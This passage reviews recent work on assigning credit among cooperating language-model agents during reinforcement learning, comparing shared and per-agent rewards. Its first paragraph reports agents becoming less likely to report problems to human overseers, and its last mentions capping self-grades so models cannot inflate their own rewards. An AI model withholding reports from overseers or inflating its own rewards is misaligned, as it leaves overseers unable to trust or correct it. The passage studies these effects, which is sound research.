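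Broadcasting probably worked here because all the agents shared one set of weights, so there was only one learner. Each update also averaged over thousands of attempts, which reduces noise. Even without separate credit, the agents came to divide their work differently. In software projects, the share of hires with a leading role rose from about 1% to 11%. Agents can also neglect whatever a shared reward leaves out. In two of three safety scenarios, they became less likely to report problems to human overseers. Zarov and colleagues suspect this happened because training never rewarded such reports, but they did not test the explanation.

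Other recent projects do separate each agent's credit. *LangMARL* (2026) uses a central critic that reads the whole record and describes each agent's contribution in words. The system then uses that description to revise the agent's instructions. *Compositional RL* (2026) trains one model alongside others that don't learn. The model receives the team's result as its reward, so its own contribution can be identified only by comparing several attempts.

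*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) trains two models together. A thinker writes down its reasoning, which a solver uses to produce the answer. The thinker's credit starts from a difference reward, which compares the team's result with the result the solver gets alone.

With one training method, separate credit beat a shared reward by 1.0 to 2.2 points on the main mathematics test for all four base models. Results on other tests were mixed. On one set of competition problems, three models gained 10 to 15 points over shared reward and the fourth lost 12.5. With another training method, separate credit lowered one model's score on the main test from 87.0% to 84.4%.

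Li and colleagues also let the two models grade themselves and each other. The grades can change a reward of +1 or −1 by at most 0.2, which limits how much the models can inflate their own rewards. This did about as well as a shared reward on the main test, and slightly better for one model. Neither comparison shows that separate credit is worth the extra computation. The thinker's credit requires the solver to answer again without help, and the researchers did not give the shared-reward teams the same extra computation.
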